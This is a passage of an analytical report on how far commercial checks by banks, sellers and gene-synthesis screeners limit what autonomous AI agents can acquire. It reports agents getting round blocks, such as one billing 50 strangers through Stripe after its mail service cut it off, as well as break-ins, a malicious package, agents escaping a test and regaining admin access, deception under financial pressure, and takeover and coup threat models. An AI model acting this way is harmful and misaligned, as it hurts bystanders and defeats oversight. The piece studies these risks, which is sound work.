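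Buying weapons or laboratory supplies involves checks besides payment. Licensed gun dealers in the United States must run a background check on most buyers, and many chemical suppliers will not ship to a home address. An agent also cannot handle goods itself, so it would need a person to receive and use them. That person may refuse, ask questions or call the police.

Hired labour is the easiest of the five to buy in small amounts. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes RentAHuman, a site where agents can directly post jobs such as delivering items, photographing places or attending meetings. Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, warns that an agent could divide a crime into tasks that look innocent to each worker. English law can treat someone who commits a crime unknowingly as the "innocent agent" of the person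 who used them, but who should be convicted is less clear when the orders came from software.

The market for people hired by AI agents may still be small. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on RentAHuman at $5 an hour. No agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself, and after two days he had earned nothing. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. One reporter's experience is weak evidence about the whole market, but it suggests agents still have difficulty as employers.

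Paying workers in cryptocurrency avoids a bank account, but the payments can be traced. In 2021 Europol helped Italian police arrest a man suspected of paying about €10,000 in Bitcoin to have his former girlfriend attacked. Investigators traced the payments to the company that had sold him the coins, and the company gave them details about him. The case supports Denton's argument about exchanges.

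### Orders for made-to-order DNA

Companies make DNA to order for researchers, who send the design over the internet and receive the DNA by post. An agent can write the order, but somebody still has to make and ship the DNA. The seller is therefore well placed to stop a dangerous project, whether a person or an agent is behind it.

Many sellers of synthetic genes compare each order with lists of dangerous material and check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. The main group of sellers that has agreed to do both is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. It says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. Because that figure measures capacity rather than the number of sellers, small firms outside the consortium may make up much more than 20% of the companies. Some of those firms screen orders too.

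The law probably will not require all sellers to screen at the end of 2026 in the United States, Britain or the European Union:

- The United States has relied on voluntary guidance since 2010. A 2024 framework would have made researchers with federal money buy only from sellers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would create a general duty, but the government would have to write detailed rules before it took effect.
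- Britain published guidance in 2024, which is also voluntary.
- The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, as part of a wider law on biotechnology. EU laws of this size usually take well over a year to pass and longer to apply.

Voluntary screening has the same weakness as the phone-number requirement that Mythos 5 got around, since a buyer needs only one seller that doesn't screen. Even sellers that screen can miss disguised orders. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent such orders to 38 companies, and 36 shipped the material. A legal duty to screen would help most if regulators also tested how well the screening works.

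Payment controls would add little to DNA screening. A DNA order can cost a few hundred dollars or less, which is below most spending caps. A bank sees the amount but not the design, while the seller sees both. The seller's check on the customer is weaker if an agent works for a real laboratory and orders through its account, but the check on the design doesn't depend on who places the order. DNA screening is a good example of how a seller's refusal could guard against a dangerous activity, but it works because the seller examines the product, not because it handles the money.

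### Whether refusals push agents elsewhere

Blocking an agent's honest income could make things worse if the agent then turned to fraud or theft. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied part of this problem at ETH Zurich by simulating an economy of small businesses run by agents instructed to make money. They published the work, *Claude Coke*, as a position paper at NeurIPS, an AI conference.

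Hollbeck and colleagues first simulated a supply chain in which ordinary coordination failures between the agents put businesses into debt, and many went bankrupt. They then examined which tools an agent in financial trouble would use to recover its losses. Finally, they tested how readily agents with a browser would complete a purchase when the web page hid the illegal context. They conclude that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses and how often, and that the way out is often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. In December 2026 they repeated the tests with 16 newer models, two of which had been altered so that they no longer refused requests.

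A simulation is good for testing whether losses change a model's choices, because researchers can give the same model the same tools with and without the losses. But it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often this would happen outside the simulation. The researchers make the harmful tools available to the agent, whereas a real agent would have to find a criminal seller and avoid being cheated. Models may also act differently when they suspect a test.

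The losses in these simulations also came from bad business, not from a bank's refusal. An agent that loses money may look for income anywhere, while one whose bank has closed its account might ask its owner to open another. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) gives some reason to think the source of the pressure matters little. Its simulated sellers faced high platform fees, a price war or general financial distress. Where buyers could rely only on a seller's reputation, sellers deceived them at broadly similar rates under all three pressures. But none of these sellers had lost access to payments, and comparing the three pressures doesn't show how much of the deception the pressure caused.

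Bottleneck Labs observed displacement on the real internet, where an agent blocked from one service turned to another. The agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent emails about its code reviews until it reached its provider's limit. It bought a subscription to another mail service and sent 113 more before that service blocked it too. Because Stripe emails invoices itself, the agent then used it to bill 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning it called this "a legitimate workaround for delivery". An agent built on Grok 4.5 did the same, billing people $81 in total. The researchers stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices after people complained about the spam.

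After hitting a limit on a free or cheap service, two of the seven agents turned to a payment firm, which delivered their messages. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Most of the agents reacted to failure by doing very little, and one chose to sleep for more than 40 hours.

Running out of money also limits displacement, since an agent that can't pay for computing has little time to look for another route. The risk is greater when a sponsor keeps the agent running after its business has failed, as Bottleneck Labs did and as a hopeful owner might. The risk comes mainly from agents with harmless goals, because an agent that already intends to steal would try to do so whether or not a bank refused it. Banks and shops could reduce the risk by giving verified agents a lawful way to trade, as the trials in Hong Kong aim to do, so that an honest agent has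 less to gain from going around them.

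## How much of an agent's reach commercial checks cover

Verified accounts would give honest agents a lawful way to trade, but most of the agents in the cases so far never dealt with a shop or a bank. The table below compares the cases. "Sponsor" means the developer, tester or owner who supplied an agent's computing power, which counts as using someone else's account. Humans were in charge in the cases marked "people".

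| Case | Main inputs | Kind of supply | Payment | What stopped it | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Computing, access, accounts | Sponsor, others' accounts, free services | None recorded | Security staff at Hugging Face and OpenAI | Copies of private code and data |
| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | Computing, a mailbox, an account | Sponsor, free services | None, after failed attempts to get money | PyPI's automatic checks removed the package | 15 real systems ran it |
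| AISI's test | Computing, accounts, a maintainer's approval | Sponsor, free services | None reported | The maintainer, then AISI's security team | No harm found |
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Computing, an account, a website | Sponsor, free services | None reported | The maintainers refused the code | A volunteer's public embarrassment |
| xz backdoor (people) | Accounts, a maintainer's trust, years of work | Free services, own labour | None known | An engineer who noticed slow logins | The backdoor reached only test versions of Linux |
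| Palisade's copying experiment | Computing, access, model files | Hacked machines, free downloads | The researchers paid for the machines | The researchers | None outside the test |
| Volt Typhoon (people) | Access, routers, servers, staff | Hacked machines, some purchases | Probably wages and server rent | Nobody, though US authorities broke up one network | Years of access to essential services |
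| Stolen AI accounts (people) | AI models | Others' accounts | The victims paid | Owners, providers and a lawsuit, in part | Large bills |
| PurpleUrchin (people) | Computing, accounts, cards | Free trials, false or stolen cards | Unpaid bills | No single event, though providers tightened their offers | Fewer free trials |
| ROME | Computing, a network connection | Sponsor | None reported | A firewall and the developers | A higher training bill |
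| False police tip | Computing, a public form | Sponsor, free service | None reported | A spam filter | None found |
| Bird's gym assistant | Computing, access to bookings | Sponsor | None reported | Bird | Another member lost a place |
| Russian and Iranian campaigns (people) | Staff, editors, schools, ChatGPT | Own purchases, free services | Salaries in the Russian case | OpenAI banned the accounts | Published articles and political reactions |
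| iLands agents | Computing, customers | Sponsor | Owners paid for computing | Lack of customers, then of money | Unwanted email |
| Seven agents with bank accounts | Computing, money, customers | Sponsor, own purchases | About $360 | Lack of customers, then the researchers | None reported |
| Cass | Computing, a card, customers | Sponsor | Its owners' money | Anti-bot checks and lack of customers | Passwords on a public website |

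Sellers stopped some of this activity. OpenAI banned the propagandists, iLands switched off agents that had run out of money, and cloud companies made free trials harder to get. But no case ended because a bank or payment firm refused to move money.

### Why counting the cases would mislead

This table can't be used to estimate how often commercial checks succeed. Most of the cases are included because they test whether an agent can do without a seller, so they include many agents that could. In several, researchers also supplied what the agent would otherwise have had to buy. Refusals rarely make the news, because when a cloud company turns an agent away at the sign-up page, for example, there is no harm to investigate.

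An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 1,000 agents set out to do harm. Sellers stop 95% of the 900 that need to buy something, and security teams stop half of the 100 that don't, so 45 of the buyers and 50 of the others succeed. Someone who studied only these 95 successes would conclude that most harmful agents need no seller, although sellers had stopped 855 agents and security teams only 50.

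The same example can also overstate how effective sellers are. If all 855 refused agents tried again without a seller and half succeeded, there would be about 430 more successes. So the value of refusals depends heavily on how many agents switch routes afterwards, and there is little evidence on that.

Taking each input separately is more useful than averaging the coverage figures for the routes, because an average would give a mailbox the same weight as the machine the agent runs on.

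### Coverage by input

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases, not measurements.

| Input | How an agent can get it without buying | What a seller or bank can refuse | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Exposed credentials, security flaws | Almost nothing | Very low |
| Accounts | Free services, others' accounts | Phone numbers, and accounts that require a card | Low |
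| Computing power | A sponsor, hacked machines, stolen AI accounts | Rented machines, AI services, new chips | Low for one agent, high for a large expansion |
| Human help | Volunteers, editors, people it deceives | Wages that go through banks or job sites | Low for favours, high for regular staff |
| Money | Theft, mining cryptocurrency | Bank accounts, card payments, currency exchange | High, with a gap for cryptocurrency |
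| Physical goods | People who already have them | Nearly every order | High |

Computing power matters most, because an agent needs it to use any other resource. Sponsors supplied it in every real incident that an agent caused, so those incidents didn't test the commercial checks on computing power, which are probably the strongest.

An agent needs every one of its inputs but only one source for each. Suppose cloud sellers turn away 95% of agents without sponsors, and an agent that can't rent a machine has a 33% chance of installing itself on a hacked one. That was the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B in the experiment by Air and colleagues, against targets much easier than most real ones. The agent's chance of getting a machine by one route or the other is

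1 − 0.95 × 0.67 ≈ 0.36.

If sellers turned away every such agent, the chance would fall only to 33%. If better security instead halved the success rate of hacking, the chance would fall to about 21%. Once sellers refuse most agents, further effort is better spent on the routes that don't involve sellers.

Denton's argument works best for money and physical goods. Most agents that tried to earn money found no customers, so no bank had reason to refuse them. The high rating for money therefore rests more on how payments work than on the cases. None of the agents got hold of anything dangerous, and Cass could not buy paperclips even with a valid card.

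Commercial checks can cover human help when an agent needs a workforce, but not when it needs only a favour. A payment firm can block wages for a hundred employees, but it is not involved when an editor accepts a free article or an administrator believes a false email.

### The checks that stopped agents

Most of the checks that worked differed in kind from a commercial refusal. The maintainer in AISI's test judged the code the agent offered, whereas a seller mainly judges the customer and will usually serve anyone whose identity and payment are good. This makes stolen accounts useful for getting past sellers, but a careful reviewer can reject malicious code even when it comes from a trusted colleague's account.

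Human review protects an individual project better than it protects the public. If every maintainer catches 90% of malicious changes and an agent submits one to each of 20 projects, the chance that at least one project accepts it is about 88%. AISI notes that no technical safeguard would have reliably stopped a more capable agent if people had been less alert.

Security teams look for suspicious behaviour, so they can catch an agent that never asks anyone for permission, but usually only after it has got inside. The alert that led OpenAI to end its test came 11 days after the agents had escaped. AISI's staff ended their runs within an hour of an alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. A new bank customer, by contrast, can do nothing until it has passed the bank's checks.

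A late response also leaves more to clean up, whereas an agent that a seller refuses at the start leaves nothing behind. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The day before, agents running a different model had found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the company's systems and used them to regain administrator access. An agent can therefore benefit from a break-in it took no part in.

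Abuse staff at platforms such as GitHub most resemble commercial gatekeepers, because they can close accounts. However, they tend to act after someone complains or a scan finds a problem, and unlike a bank, they can seldom recognise an agent that returns under a new name.

Sponsors had the most complete control, since an agent stops when its computers stop. But they were slow to use it, mostly because they didn't know what their agents were doing. For each evaluation, AISI now requires a justification for internet access, which used to be normal in this kind of test. Like a bank's check, this one happens before the agent acts, but it doesn't depend on a sale.

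### Bostrom's six superpowers

These cases came to light because somebody noticed an agent or set up an experiment, so they may leave out routes that a more capable agent would take. A list drawn up in advance can help find the gaps. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers" that might let an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

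Economic productivity means earning money to spend on the takeover, so it depends on markets. Buyers and sellers could also refuse far more trades than they do now. When the reading group discussed an AI system that made trillions from trading shares, one participant objected that the world would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant.

An agent that was good enough at hacking could steal much of what it would otherwise have to buy. Bostrom's hypothetical AI system would use hacking to escape human control and to steal hardware, money and infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face and the copying experiments are early, limited examples.

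Strategizing takes little besides computing power, and so does social manipulation once the agent has somebody's attention. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* raises some doubt that either can become a superpower. It repeats its authors' prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments don't settle this, since participants gave up almost nothing by changing an opinion or signing a petition.

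Technology research and intelligence amplification, in which an AI system improves its own abilities, need sellers for only some steps. An agent can write software on computers it already has, but it needs materials to build weapons, and chips and electricity to train a larger model. None of the cases shows an agent using either route to gain power. Kapoor and colleagues report that when leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected their papers. The team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

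Commercial checks therefore cover one of the six routes well and two in part. For the other three, the checks matter mainly if the agent has to buy its own computing.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if the AI system greatly exceeds the rest of civilisation combined at it, and no agent in these cases comes near that. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent computer and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

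### Authority that firms and governments hand over

Bostrom's list covers skills that an agent could use to take power, but people may also give it power. None of the incidents involves a government or large firm putting an agent in charge of something important. If one did, the agent would not have to hack or deceive anyone. The organization would pay for the computing, open the accounts and tell staff to follow the agent's instructions. A bank would see the agent as part of an established customer. Banks may also give authority to AI systems, and if a bank lets one decide whom to refuse, the bank's checks are only as good as that system.

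*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies in this way even if no AI system tried to take it. At present, people influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, so a government that ruined its workers would soon be in ruin too.

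If AI systems became better and cheaper than people at most work, a firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. States would feel similar pressure from rival states. As states came to need their citizens less, they would have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they hardly tax them. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order, which AI replacements might not do. People might still vote, and the economy might grow quickly, but what people wanted would have little effect on the government or the economy.

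*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people would still own the machines, so income that no longer went to workers would go to owners, and governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. According to the notes, most people might lose influence, but the few who run the leading states and AI companies would probably not compete so fiercely that they lost control too, because they could ask truthful AI advisers where the competition was leading and agree to stop. The notes include a guess that even these leaders losing control is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They add that handing decisions to AI systems could be good for people if those systems really shared human aims.

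This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. It matters less to the question of gatekeeping, because sellers would take part willingly whether AI systems or a few owners ended up with the power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the process would go so smoothly. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise, argue and sometimes fight. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that grow rich from AI to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The history of past technologies supports Jedlička's view that people would resist, but it doesn't show that they would necessarily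 win.

Researchers also disagree about how fast authority is moving to AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has taken decades to spread in high-stakes work, largely because of safety concerns. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is quickly becoming essential to running US critical infrastructure, faster than operators can protect against the risks. Both may be right, because a power company can use AI to predict demand long before it lets AI cut off power to a district. But staff who follow the system's advice every day may have handed over the decision without meaning to.

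Authority could also change hands suddenly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group might use AI to seize a state. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

- A leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey only the leader.
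- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would then pass them on when designing the next generation.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons.

All three routes would require AI far more capable than that of 2025, and the first two would also require governments or armies to use it widely. The cases in this field are therefore hypothetical scenarios rather than actual incidents.

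An AI company could help prevent a coup by refusing to supply a system that obeys a president's unlawful orders, and Forethought recommends that contracts with governments rule out such uses. But it thinks the leaders of AI companies are themselves among those most likely to attempt a coup, so a company's refusal is not enough. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power.

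*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that delegating to AI makes a state more capable but leaves its leaders dependent on AI systems and the firms that provide them. Dividing control among several suppliers protects the state only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. If a government buys from three AI companies that all rent machines from the same cloud provider, whoever controls that provider can switch off all three.

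### Whether small incidents can add up to power over the world

A sceptic can accept that agents broke into companies without paying and still deny that this brings them any closer to power over the world, because that would take hardware, staff and money, which commercial checks cover best. To match a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, for example, an agent would need to hijack about five billion television boxes. Forethought expects that AI companies could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers by 2030, but that assumes a rich company's computing power rather than what an agent could steal.

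Volt Typhoon supports the sceptic in one respect. It is the only case in the table with years of access to essential services, and a state pays its staff and protects them from arrest. An agent with the same access would have to maintain it alone, and each extra machine it used would give defenders another chance to notice it.

An agent doesn't have to build a cluster if it can take over an existing one. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. The cluster ran test environments, and OpenAI noticed the same day, so this falls well short of capturing the computers that run leading models. But no seller could have prevented it by refusing a sale. Agents can also supply some of their own labour. OpenAI reports that they divided up the work on their message board, and that some stopped pursuing their own tasks to collect access and credentials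 for the group.

Not every kind of power requires size. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Someone who controlled such an update could do similar damage without owning any of those computers. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An agent in the right place might likewise need to control only a small part of a country's infrastructure.

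Much of this disagreement comes from treating harm and lasting power as the same thing. An agent can do great harm with an hour's access to the right system, but to keep power it has to go on running while people cancel its credentials, repair their systems and look for its copies. The sceptic is right that no agent in these cases came close to doing that. But the agents mostly stayed small because their sponsors could switch them off and nobody had given them much authority. Commercial refusals would matter more for an agent that tried to grow without a sponsor, and no public case has tested that.

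Some agents will get past every kind of check, so Kapoor and colleagues want resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, to become central to defending against AI risks. They call it the most neglected part of that defence today. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against an intruder, whether the intruder bought access, stole it or found it online.

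Resilience also has limits. Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI transforms society. That would give defenders time, but it may also delay the backups and manual controls they need. Resilience helps less when people hand over authority willingly, because nothing breaks, so nobody starts a recovery. Recovery also requires people who can still do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will soon replace them, so a water company that wants to be able to run its pumps by hand will have to keep paying people to practise.
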